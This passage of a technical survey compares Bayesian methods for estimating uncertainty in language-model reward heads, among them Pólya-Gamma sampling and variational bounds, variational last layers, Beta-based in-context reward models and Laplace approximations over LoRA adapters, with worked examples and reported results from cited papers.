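The two sides are equal at z = c and z = −c. Durante and Rigon (2017), in *Conditionally conjugate mean-field variational Bayes for logistic models*, proved that the bound is itself an ELBO, for the Pólya-Gamma variable of a single comparison with w held fixed. Before that, the method worked well but seemed to lack a proper justification, because it appeared to replace the likelihood with a smaller function and then compute the posterior for the wrong model.

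The result is easy to check. The joint density of the outcome and ω is ½ exp(z/2 − ωz²/2) p(ω), where p is the PG(1, 0) density. The density of PG(1, c) is cosh(c/2) exp(−ωc²/2) p(ω). In their ratio the complicated factor p(ω) cancels. Taking the logarithm and averaging over ω leaves

z/2 − log(2 cosh(c/2)) − θ(z² − c²)/2, with θ = tanh(c/2)/(2c),

which is Jaakkola and Jordan's bound, because log(2 cosh(c/2)) = c/2 − log σ(c). Their algorithm is therefore ordinary variational inference for the exact logistic model, with the ω's included among the unknowns. Durante and Rigon use this connection to derive a version that processes the data in small batches.

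### Why the spread is too narrow

With three wins and λ = 1/4, the updates reduce to P = 0.25 + 3θ and m = 1.5/P. Starting from c = 0, successive updates give means of 1.50, 1.77, 1.85 and 1.87, and converge to a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.12.

| | Exact | Laplace | Variational Pólya-Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.05 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| Standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
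| Probability of a fourth win | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Posterior mass below 0 | 4.7% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Posterior mass above 4.11 | 7.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Estimate of Z | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.232 |

The variational mean and predicted probability are more accurate than Laplace's, but the standard deviation is less accurate. The close match below zero is a coincidence, because the mean is too low, which adds mass there, and the spread is too small, which removes about as much. Above 4.11, both errors remove mass.

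Most of the missing width comes from treating w and the ω's as independent, and little comes from forcing the answer to be Gaussian. Minimising the same divergence directly over Gaussians for w, without any ω's, gives a mean of 2.04 and a standard deviation of 1.30. In the true joint posterior, w and the ω's are closely linked, since large weights go with small ω's and so with wide Gaussians. The sampler preserves that link, but the variational version uses one typical value of ω, which removes the 0.41 of variance between the Gaussians' centres and lowers the conditional variance from 1.37 to 1.25.

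The problem grows as comparisons become more one-sided. The factor θ plays the same role as p(1 − p) in the Laplace Hessian, but it falls much more slowly:

| Size of reward difference | True curvature p(1 − p) | Pólya-Gamma weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.099 |

At a reward difference of 5, the variational method treats a comparison as 15 times as informative as the curvature implies. In the earlier example, the weight whose comparisons split 99 to 1 has an exact posterior standard deviation of 0.72 and a variational one of 0.28. For the weight with a 50–50 split, both are 0.20, so no single multiplier can correct both weights. A reward head trained on many obvious comparisons would therefore be most overconfident about the size of large reward differences. The sign of these differences is rarely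 in doubt, so the harm depends on whether the application uses their size.

### Tighter bounds and their price

The Pólya-Gamma bound is at least as tight everywhere as any other quadratic lower bound that touches the log-likelihood at the same point. De Leeuw and Lange first proved this in 2009, and Anceschi, Rigon and colleagues (2024) give a new proof in *Optimal lower bounds for logistic log-likelihoods*. The result follows from symmetry, because log σ(z) takes the same value at z and −z apart from the linear term z/2. The Pólya-Gamma bound touches the curve at both c and −c, so a flatter quadratic that touches it at c would rise above it at −c. Because the bound must stay valid even where a prediction is badly wrong, it curves too sharply around good predictions.

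An older bound, from Böhning and Lindsay (1988), uses a curvature of 1/4 everywhere, the same constant weight suggested earlier as a shortcut for the Laplace Hessian. The Pólya-Gamma bound is always at least as tight.

Anceschi and colleagues then add a multiple of |z| to a quadratic, which puts a kink at zero. The resulting bound touches log σ(z) at zero as well as at c and −c, and it is never looser than the Pólya-Gamma bound. It also curves less away from the kink. For c = 5, their formula gives a curvature of 0.052, which is about half the Pólya-Gamma weight but still eight times the true curvature of log σ(z) at c.

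The kinks make each update harder because a sum of terms in |wᵀδᵢ| is not quadratic. The approximate posterior is therefore no longer Gaussian, and even its peak has no closed form. Anceschi and colleagues find the peak by quadratic programming, with computation per iteration that grows as nd·min(n, d) + n²·max(n, d) for n comparisons and d weights. With a quadratic bound, it grows as the first term alone. When there are more weights than comparisons, the two terms grow at the same rate, but with 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights, the second is about 230 times the first.

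Their experiments are all in the favourable regime. One dataset has 3,571 gene-expression measurements for 35 people with leukaemia, and the other has 9,171 predictors for 40 patients in a study of bowel disease. The new bound needed fewer iterations and less total time on both. These experiments only find the MAP estimate, which is the same under either bound, so they do not test whether the tighter bound gives the better posterior spread that a reward head would need.

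### What a sweep costs

For a head of width 4,096 and 62,000 comparisons, one Gibbs sweep takes about as much computation as building and factoring the Laplace Hessian once. That is about 10¹² multiplications, or a tenth of a second on the hardware assumed earlier. Nearly all of them go into computing the precision matrix P. Computing wᵀδ for every pair adds only about 250 million multiplications, and drawing each ω takes only a few random numbers. At this rate, 10,000 sweeps take about 17 minutes. Storing 1,000 draws of the weights takes 16 MB. Scoring a new pair under all of them takes 4 million multiplications, half as many as the triangular solve needed for a Laplace variance.

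A variational iteration takes about twice as much computation as a Gibbs sweep if both exploit symmetry, because it also computes δᵀP⁻¹δ for every comparison. The variational method makes up for this by needing far fewer iterations. Computing time is therefore a weak argument against either method for a head of this size, provided the features are fixed.

The sampler depends on that condition. Given the ω's, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the reward difference, which is linear in w but not in the parameters of the language model that produces φ. If those parameters were also unknown, step 2 would have no closed form. Even if another algorithm trained the language model between sweeps, each update would make the stored feature differences obsolete, and recomputing them would require running the model on 124,000 answers.

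Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data, and the sampler does not adapt well to these. Suppose each sweep used 1,000 comparisons and multiplied their sums by 62 to approximate the sums over the whole dataset. The Gaussian's centre would then change from batch to batch. In directions where the data dominate the prior, the centres would scatter by roughly √62, or about eight, posterior standard deviations, so the draws would mostly reflect the choice of batch.

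One can instead redraw only 1,000 of the ω's at a time, keep the other 61,000 in the precision matrix, and still target the exact posterior. Each partial sweep needs its own Cholesky factorisation, so refreshing all the ω's this way takes more than twice as much computation as one full sweep, but it also yields 62 draws of w. Durante and Rigon's batch method solves an easier problem, because it only has to find one Gaussian and can average out the noise between batches with shrinking steps.

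### Ranking essays with one strength per item

Jayasinghe and colleagues apply the sampler to pairwise comparisons of N essays, the kind of data the Bradley-Terry model was designed for. Each essay has a single strength and no features. In reward-head notation, δ has a 1 for the winning essay, a −1 for the losing one and zeros elsewhere. The strengths must sum to zero, which fixes the additive constant that comparisons cannot determine.

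The model also learns the scale of the strengths, which corresponds to learning λ. The strengths are the product ξη, where ξ is a single number with a Gaussian prior and the entries of η have a Gaussian prior whose variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution. This gives the combined scale a half-t prior, which avoids the poor behaviour of an inverse-gamma prior near zero, and keeps every conditional distribution standard. Each sweep draws the ω's, then η, ξ and the variance.

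A simpler form of the idea could work for a reward head. With a gamma prior on λ of shape a and rate b, the extra step is to draw λ from a gamma distribution with shape a + d/2 and rate b + ‖w‖²/2. This adds almost no computation, and the draws of w would then also reflect uncertainty about λ.

Each experiment simulates 5 to 25 essays, with 5 to 30 comparisons per essay. The essays' abilities come from a truncated normal distribution with a spread of 15. To decide a comparison, the simulation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.0001 and 10 to both abilities and picks the essay with the higher result. Each setting has 50 runs, and the error measure is the fraction of pairs that the final ranking puts in the wrong order.

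The model generally ranked essays more accurately than an earlier Bayesian method by Gray and colleagues, which gives each pair its own Beta distribution. With 10 essays, 100 comparisons and noise of 5, it got a median of 2 of the 45 pairs wrong when each comparison used the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses left that median unchanged. At noise of 10, choosing pairs to separate the strengths more clearly got 7% of pairs wrong, compared with 9% when choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome.

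The uncertainty estimates were also reasonable in the example that Jayasinghe and colleagues show in detail. Two of the five essays had true abilities of 66 and 65, and the posterior spread their probable ranks much as the simulation's noise would. It assigned high probability to specific ranks for the clear best and worst essays.

These results favour sharing strengths across comparisons over treating pairs separately. They do not isolate the benefit of exact sampling, because no competing method fitted the same model with a Laplace or variational approximation. There were also at most 25 unknown strengths, so the results give little evidence about how the sampler would behave with thousands of correlated weights.

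Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true strengths even when earlier answers determine the next question, as long as every pair keeps appearing in a positive share of the comparisons. Greedy selection can break that condition. In one experiment with 15 essays and 450 comparisons, choosing the most uncertain pair each time left half of the possible pairs uncompared. The rankings were no worse, but the convergence guarantee no longer applied. Picking some pairs at random restores it.

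### No known use on a reward head

Four searches of arXiv found no paper that applies Pólya-Gamma augmentation to the reward head of a language model, with either sampling or variational inference. The closest work is *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates item rewards together with the reliability of the people comparing them. It gives each worker a competence β between −1 and 1 and sets the probability of the observed choice to σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ is the winner's reward and r₂ is the loser's. A worker with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 systematically prefers the worse item.

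Their algorithm replaces each ω by its mean at the current estimates. The rewards and the competences then each have a closed-form update given the other. The algorithm returns a single best estimate with no posterior distribution, so it uses Pólya-Gamma variables only for fast optimisation.

On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces looks older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. It took 6.6 seconds, while an earlier method that fits the same kind of model by gradient descent took 83 seconds and reached 79.20%. The advantage over plain Bradley-Terry became large only when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the data. They suggest future work on reward learning from features, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

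Other applications of Pólya-Gamma augmentation each have something in common with a reward head. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty with Pólya-Gamma Augmentation for Dialog Retrieval Models* (2023) uses it in a Gaussian process classifier that selects responses in a dialogue. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (2020) applies it to logistic functions of the difference between two class scores, which is the Bradley-Terry form. *PG-TS* (2018) uses the Gibbs sampler to draw one weight vector from the posterior, then chooses the action with the highest score under that vector.

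The main reason no one has applied the sampler to reward heads is probably that developers usually fine-tune the whole reward model, whereas the sampler needs a frozen one. For a frozen model, a run of a few thousand sweeps would be feasible. It would provide a full-width reference posterior, which no reward model appears to have had, for checking approximations that need less compute.

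## Variational last layers trained together with the features

Unlike the Pólya-Gamma sampler, a variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) can learn its posterior while the rest of the network is still training. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, place a Gaussian N(m, S) over the last layer's weights and train m, S and the rest of the network by gradient steps on a single objective. For a reward head, the natural objective is the ELBO,

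∑ᵢ E[log σ(wᵀδᵢ)] − KL(N(m, S) ‖ N(0, λ⁻¹I)),

where the expectation is over w drawn from N(m, S). The first term rewards weights that predict the annotators' choices. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, which has a closed form for two Gaussians:

½(λ tr S + λ‖m‖² − log det S − d log λ − d).

The first term is a sum over comparisons, so a mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, which lets the head train alongside a language model.

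### A bound that avoids sampling

Harrison and colleagues designed their method for classifiers, in which each class k has its own weight vector and a score zₖ = wₖᵀφ. The log-probability of the correct class is its score minus log ∑ₖ exp(zₖ), and the average of that second part has no closed form. Their Theorem 2 moves the average inside the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, this can only increase the subtracted part, so the result is a lower bound. The average of exp(z) for a Gaussian z is exp(mean + variance/2), so no sampling is needed:

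E[log p(class y)] ≥ m_yᵀφ − log ∑ₖ exp(mₖᵀφ + ½φᵀSₖφ).

Harrison and colleagues' version can also include noise in the scores. The bound lies below the ELBO, and they acknowledge that it is not tight. They mention tighter bounds for logistic regression but prefer this one for its simplicity.

Their paper does not cover comparisons, but the same step gives a pairwise version. Since log σ(z) = −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and wᵀδ is Gaussian with mean mᵀδ and variance δᵀSδ,

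E[log σ(wᵀδ)] ≥ −log(1 + exp(−mᵀδ + ½δᵀSδ)).

With frozen features, the resulting objective is concave in m and S together, so it has a single optimum.

### Two answers share one weight vector

It is tempting to reuse a VBLL classifier by treating the two answers as two classes. Separate weights for each class would then let the same answer receive different rewards depending on whether it was listed first or second. Using one set of weights but keeping the classifier's formula is also a mistake. For a winner a and a loser b, that formula gives

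−log(exp(½φₐᵀSφₐ) + exp(−mᵀδ + ½φ_bᵀSφ_b)).

This is still a valid lower bound, because Jensen's inequality doesn't require independence. But it penalises the variance of each reward, most of which may cancel in the difference. In the earlier two-weight example, the answers have features (3, 1) and (3, 0), so the comparisons provide no information about the first weight. If that weight's standard deviation stays at its prior value of 2, the classifier's formula gives about −18.7 per comparison, while the pairwise formula gives −0.2. Maximising the classifier's formula shrinks the standard deviation to 0.38 without any evidence from the data, while maximising the pairwise formula leaves it at 2.

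*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same cancellation for an answer scored against a group average. Under a Gaussian over the head, the uncertainty depends only on the difference between the answer's features and the group's average features. Separate variances do make sense for variation in human preferences, which is a different kind of uncertainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer its own variance to represent this variation, and adds the variances to compare two answers.

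### What the looser bound costs

With three wins and λ = 1/4, the optimum of the pairwise bound satisfies m = 12σ(−m + S/2) and S = 4/(m + 1). The table compares this solution with the best Gaussian under the ordinary ELBO.

| | Exact | Jensen bound | Ordinary ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.04 |
| Standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Probability of a fourth win | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
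| Posterior mass below 0 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Posterior mass above 4.11 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Estimate of Z | 0.273 | 0.245 | 0.270 |

The Jensen bound puts the mean too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors make the prediction overconfident. It gives a fourth win a probability of 0.85, the same as using the MAP weight and ignoring uncertainty.

The narrowness persists with more data. Setting the gradient with respect to S to zero gives

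S⁻¹ = λI + ∑ᵢ uᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ, with uᵢ = σ(−mᵀδᵢ + ½δᵢᵀSδᵢ).

When data are plentiful, the variance term is small and uᵢ is approximately the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not happen. If the model correctly assigns probability p to one side, uᵢ is 1 − p in a fraction p of cases and p in the rest. Its average is therefore 2p(1 − p), twice the correct curvature of p(1 − p). This makes the bound's standard deviations too small by a factor of about √2, as if each comparison had been counted twice.

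For the weight whose 100 comparisons split 50–50, the bound gives a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with an exact value of 0.20. For the 99–1 split, it gives 0.56, compared with 0.72. The variational Pólya-Gamma method gives 0.20 and 0.28 for the same two cases, so the bound's errors are more uniform and therefore easier to correct.

There is little reason to use Jensen's inequality for a reward head. The ordinary ELBO requires only the average of log σ(z) over a one-dimensional Gaussian, which a quadrature rule with about 20 points computes accurately. Its gradients are also one-dimensional averages. At width 4,096, 20 extra evaluations of a logistic function take negligible compute compared with δᵀSδ. Jensen's inequality is more useful for a classifier with 100 classes, where the average is over 100 random scores.

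### Training the features as well

Harrison and colleagues describe two main ways to train. Full training fits the network and the distribution over the last layer together. Post-training starts with an ordinary trained network, freezes its features and then fits m and S, starting m at the trained head. The researchers also test a version with uncertainty in the features, which requires sampling.

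When a reward model's features are frozen, the Laplace approximation is a simple alternative to VBLL post-training, since it needs only one convex fit and one Hessian. The ordinary ELBO gives a more accurate mean in the three-win example, but the gain is modest. The case for VBLL is stronger in full training, because the features keep changing and a Hessian would soon be out of date.

The KL term controls how far the distribution moves from the prior. Harrison and colleagues average the loss over the data, so they divide the KL term by n to match. Some users tune the term's weight. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), which tests VBLL as a baseline, quotes the VBLL code tutorial's advice that raising the weight is the simplest way to control the scale of uncertainty.

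For the pairwise Jensen bound, the equation for S⁻¹ suggests doubling the KL weight. This halves the contribution of every comparison, which cancels the double counting where data are plentiful and leaves directions that no comparison informs at the prior. The standard deviations for the two 100-comparison weights become 0.20 and 0.68. However, doubling the KL weight also pulls the mean more strongly toward the prior. The mean after three wins falls to 1.69 and the predicted probability of a fourth win falls to 0.79, which is now too low. The ordinary ELBO avoids this trade-off.

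Learning the features creates a second risk, which no choice of bound removes. Multiplying every feature by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. In the three-win example, this raises the exact marginal likelihood from 0.27 to 0.47, so training would favour it. It also raises the probability of a fourth win from 0.83 to 0.99, based on the same three comparisons. The distribution over w is still a correct posterior for the new features, but it does not account for their having been chosen to fit the data.

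Harrison and colleagues expected full training to make the posterior too concentrated when the prior on the network's weights is weak, but they report that the randomness of mini-batch training prevented this in practice. However, their evidence comes from other tasks, and a reward model with billions of trainable parameters, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, has more freedom to overfit.

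Features can also lose the information that a Bayesian head needs. If the network maps very different answers to similar feature vectors, δᵀSδ is small for unfamiliar pairs as well as familiar ones. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) argue in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* that LoRA encourages this. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds small low-rank matrices to a model's frozen weights, and they find that the learned updates collapse to nearly a single direction whatever rank the user allows. Their remedy, PoLAR, constrains the matrices so that the update keeps several directions.

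A full covariance S is practical to compute, with time and memory proportional to the square of the width. For 4,096 features, a triangular factor of S adds 8.4 million parameters, about a thousandth of an 8-billion-parameter model. A diagonal S takes time and memory proportional to the width, but it cannot represent correlations between weights, which largely determine the uncertainty of a reward difference.

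### Results on classifiers and bandits

The 2024 experiments did not include reward models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, full VBLL training achieved 96.4% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. It also reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy, from 2.8% to 2.2%, though last-layer Laplace had a lower ECE of 1.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, VBLL had the lowest ECE at 4.0%, compared with 10.7% for the ordinary network and 21.0% for Laplace.

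Harrison and colleagues also tested VBLL on film reviews. This setting is closer to that of a reward head, because it used frozen features from OPT-175B, a large language model, and had two possible labels. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 reviews. With the smaller training sets, VBLL had clearly lower ECE than an ordinary small network and assigned higher probability to the correct labels.

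They also tested VBLL in a bandit problem, where a program learns which of five actions gives the most reward by trying them. The program drew weights from the VBLL posterior and chose the action that looked best under each draw. In the second-hardest setting reported, its cumulative regret, a measure of reward lost while learning, was 4.8, against 9.0 for the best alternative. This is encouraging for choosing which comparisons to request. However, the result does not test the Jensen bound, because the bandit used numeric rewards, for which the variational bound can be exact.

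In a later test, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using PoLAR and the Jensen bound. They also tried keeping the VBLL mean but replacing its covariance with one from the Laplace Hessian. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Benchmark | VBLL | VBLL mean, Laplace covariance | Ordinary training, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
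| WinoGrande, small | 8.2 | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 8.8 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.9 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 3.0 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Xiang and colleagues write that VBLL without the Laplace step was better calibrated than last-layer Laplace on every dataset, but in their results this holds for only four of the six. The 15.1 is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.3 across runs. The improvement from replacing the covariance is more consistent. They suggest that the replacement helps because gradient training may not capture the exact curvature at the final weights. The Jensen bound is another likely cause. In a classifier, it weights each example by the predicted class probability p instead of the correct p(1 − p), so its covariance is too narrow even after perfect optimisation.

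They defend the bound by showing that its gap from a sampled ELBO falls from 8.27 at the start of training to below 0.35 after 50 steps. But a small gap in the objective does not guarantee an accurate covariance. In the three-win example, a gap of 0.10 reduces the standard deviation from 1.30 to 1.13.

### Can a Gaussian layer express the right uncertainty?

Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, make the more basic criticism that a Gaussian over a linear layer always gives a Gaussian distribution of scores, which cannot be skewed or have heavy tails. They propose a Bayesian hidden layer with nonlinear units and compute the exact distribution of its output. When predicting the size of insurance claims, which include a few enormous ones, their method beat VBLL by a median of 0.115 in log-likelihood per claim. On frozen CIFAR-100 features,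 its ECE was 3.1%, against 5.4% for VBLL. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 2.5%, worse than the 1.9% for VBLL and 1.3% for last-layer Laplace.

In an earlier paper, *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) also object to the Gaussian prior. They generate the prior with a neural network and sample the posterior with a diffusion model, which loses most of VBLL's simplicity.

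The criticism applies to reward heads, since even the posterior after three wins is skewed. But in that example most of VBLL's error comes from the Jensen bound, and the best Gaussian under the ordinary ELBO is noticeably wrong only in the tails. Skewness matters more for decisions that depend on rare, very large reward differences than for predicting which answer people will prefer.

### Variational reward models so far

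Searches found no published reward model with a Gaussian VBLL head. *RewardUQ* has a Gaussian head but fits it with a Laplace approximation. The closest variational method is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its reward is also a product of features and head weights, but both are random and non-negative. The prior is a gamma distribution. The approximate posterior is a Weibull distribution, so gradients can pass through its samples. The language model and the distributions are trained together under the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

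All answers share the head weights in this model, so uncertainty in those weights can cancel in the difference between two answers' rewards, as it should. The random features have a separate distribution for each answer and represent noise in preferences. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation and better performance on unfamiliar data. Because the model also changes the features and favours sparse weights, we cannot credit these gains to the posterior over the head alone.

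*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) learns a distribution over each user's preferences and averages σ over a Gaussian reward difference during training. *VRM* (2026) treats the prompt-dependent importance of objectives such as safety as a hidden variable. Neither model gives a posterior over one shared set of head weights.

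### A Beta distribution on the preference probability

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* introduces variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), which avoids the problem of the logistic likelihood by placing a Beta distribution directly on the probability z that one answer beats another. Every term in the objective then has a closed form.

The model reads some example comparisons before it scores an answer, and its head has two outputs: a utility u and a confidence score s. For a preferred answer with outputs u₊ and s₊ and a rejected one with u₋ and s₋, the distribution of z is Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), where

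μ = σ(u₊ − u₋) and τ = log(1 + exp(s₊)) + log(1 + exp(s₋)) + 1.

The mean μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability. The concentration τ determines how narrow the distribution is around it. The loss for one comparison is

ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ) + (c/N) KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

where ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of log Γ), N is the number of examples and c is a constant. The first two terms are the average of −log z, and the KL term pulls z towards a uniform distribution.

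ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2%, so ICRM's main advantage is that its preferences can be changed at test time. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time, which a fixed reward model cannot do.

In a test with 32 examples, ECE was 0.10 with the KL term and 0.25 without it. To compute this unusual form of ECE, the experimenters reversed a fraction of the examples and measured how closely the share of reversed choices on new pairs matched that fraction. A low value therefore shows that the model responds in proportion to its examples, but not that its 80% predictions are right 80% of the time.

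ICRM also served as the reward for training a small model on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 test reached 53.8% with c = 0.1, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for checking answers directly. With c = 0.5 it was 50.2%, so the advantage depends on c. The reward multiplied u by a positive function of s, which makes the ranking of answers partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged but can change which answer has the highest reward.

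The larger loss is the posterior over weights. ICRM has no matrix S that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and no covariance to show how one comparison informs another. The network learns τ as an ordinary output, and the loss gives it little reason to reflect the amount of data. If annotators prefer one answer in a fraction p of repeated comparisons, the average loss is lowest at

Beta(1 + pN/c, 1 + (1 − p)N/c).

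The best concentration τ is therefore 2 + N/c, which does not depend on p or on how many times annotators judged the pair. With c = 0.1 and N = 8 examples, τ should be 82 for every pair. It can vary between pairs only because the network does not fit them all perfectly.

Other methods in which a network outputs its own confidence have similar problems. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (*probly*, 2026) tested two such methods, called evidential methods, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Both were worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which predictions to withhold, and both were among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. The study did not include ICRM, but its τ would need the same kind of check before anyone used it to choose which comparisons to collect.

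## Laplace over LoRA adapters: uncertainty beyond the head

The methods so far put a distribution over the head weights and treat the features φ as known. Two answers with the same features therefore get the same uncertainty, and the difference between their rewards is exactly zero with zero variance, even if one resembles thousands of training answers and the other is in a language that no annotator read.

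This matters less when the comparisons were not used to train the features. Cercola and colleagues, for example, attach a small head to a frozen language model. Many developers also fine-tune the language model on the comparisons, in which case having too few comparisons leaves both the features and the head uncertain.

### Low-rank adapters

A distribution over all the weights of a language model would be far too large to store. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem smaller. With a frozen weight matrix W₀ and small trained matrices A and B, a layer with input a produces

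h = W₀a + BAa.

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of a model shaped like Llama2-7B requires 4.2 million adapter weights. A full covariance matrix for those weights would still take up about 70 terabytes.

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which fits a compressed Laplace approximation to the adapter weights after ordinary fine-tuning, and tests it on classifiers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applies the method to a reward model, using the Bradley-Terry model as the likelihood.

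### From trained adapters to a reward variance

Let θ stand for all the adapter weights and θ̂ for their trained values. Write J(x, y) for the gradient of the reward with respect to θ at θ̂, as a row vector. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the reward difference and

Dᵢ = J(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − J(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

its gradient. Differentiating the negative log posterior twice gives

λI + ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) DᵢᵀDᵢ − ∑ᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ∇²dᵢ.

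The first sum can only add curvature. The second appears because the reward is not linear in the adapter weights, and it can have either sign. If it makes the total curvature negative in some direction, the matrix has no inverse that could serve as a covariance. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops this term, leaving

H = λI + ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) DᵢᵀDᵢ, Σ = H⁻¹.

Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information instead, which averages the squared gradient of the log-likelihood over the outcomes that the model predicts. For a comparison the two are identical: the gradient is (1 − p)D with probability p and −pD with probability 1 − p, so the average of its outer product is p(1 − p)DᵀD. (Anyone implementing the method from the 2023 paper should check the signs. The printed covariance formula adds λI to the Hessian of the log-likelihood, where it should subtract it.)

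For prediction, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

r(x, y; θ) ≈ r(x, y; θ̂) + J(x, y)(θ − θ̂).

Since θ is Gaussian, each reward is Gaussian with variance JΣJᵀ. The difference between the rewards for answers a and b has variance DΣDᵀ, where D = J(x, a) − J(x, b). As before, MacKay's formula turns this difference into a win probability.

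If we freeze the adapters and treat the head weights as random instead, we recover the head-level method exactly. The reward is then wᵀφ, so J = φᵀ and D = δᵀ. Because this reward is linear in w, the dropped term is zero, the linear approximation is exact, and H is the Hessian derived earlier. Linearised Laplace-LoRA is therefore the same calculation with 4.2 million gradient features in place of the head's 4,096 features.

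If the head and adapters are both random and the posterior treats them as independent, the total variance is the sum of δᵀΣδ from the head and DΣDᵀ from the adapters, where each Σ is a separate covariance. The adapter term can be positive even when δ = 0, because the gradient D depends on how the network computed the features. But it is large only when D points in directions that the training comparisons constrained weakly, so an unfamiliar answer whose reward barely responds to the adapters gets little variance from this term. The pretrained weights W₀ are fixed, so the variance leaves out any uncertainty about them.

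### Storing the curvature

If a linear layer receives an input a, and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, then the weight gradient is gaᵀ. The outer product of this gradient with itself is the Kronecker product aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, a matrix in which each entry of aaᵀ multiplies a copy of ggᵀ. Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) keeps a separate block for each weight matrix. Within each block, it replaces the sum of these Kronecker products over inputs with one Kronecker product of two sums, one of the aaᵀ terms and one of the ggᵀ terms, suitably scaled.

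Laplace-LoRA treats A and B as two separate layers. Each has an 8 × 8 factor and a 4,096 × 4,096 factor, and the larger factor is as big as the weight matrix that LoRA leaves frozen. The 64 adapted matrices in the example would need 128 of these large factors, which would take 8.6 GB. Yang and colleagues instead approximate each large factor by UUᵀ, where U has only about ten columns. Their algorithm appends each new vector to U as a column, computes a singular value decomposition and keeps the ten components with the largest singular values. All the factors then take about 21 MB.

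With LLᵀ as the small factor and G as the 4,096 × 8 gradient for one adapter matrix, that matrix contributes

‖G‖²/λ − vᵀM⁻¹v/λ², where v = vec(UᵀGL) and M = I + (LᵀL ⊗ UᵀU)/λ.

Here vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. M is only 80 × 80, so the calculation is quick. Its size also means that the compressed posterior can have more precision than the prior in at most 80 of the 32,768 directions in each adapter matrix. Discarding components only removes curvature, so this step makes the posterior wider.

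### How factored curvature treats a pair

The derivation needs DᵀD, the outer product of the gradient difference D = J₊ − J₋, where J₊ and J₋ are the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers. Expanding it gives each answer's own term, J₊ᵀJ₊ and J₋ᵀJ₋, and two cross terms, −J₊ᵀJ₋ and −J₋ᵀJ₊. Because both answers pass through the same weights, whether a factored method keeps the cross terms depends on how it combines the two answers.

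*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes two ways to handle a layer that processes several rows per data point. K-FAC-expand treats the rows as separate data points. K-FAC-reduce combines them before taking outer products. Neither suits a pair. At the head, expand gives

p(1 − p)(φ₊φ₊ᵀ + φ₋φ₋ᵀ)

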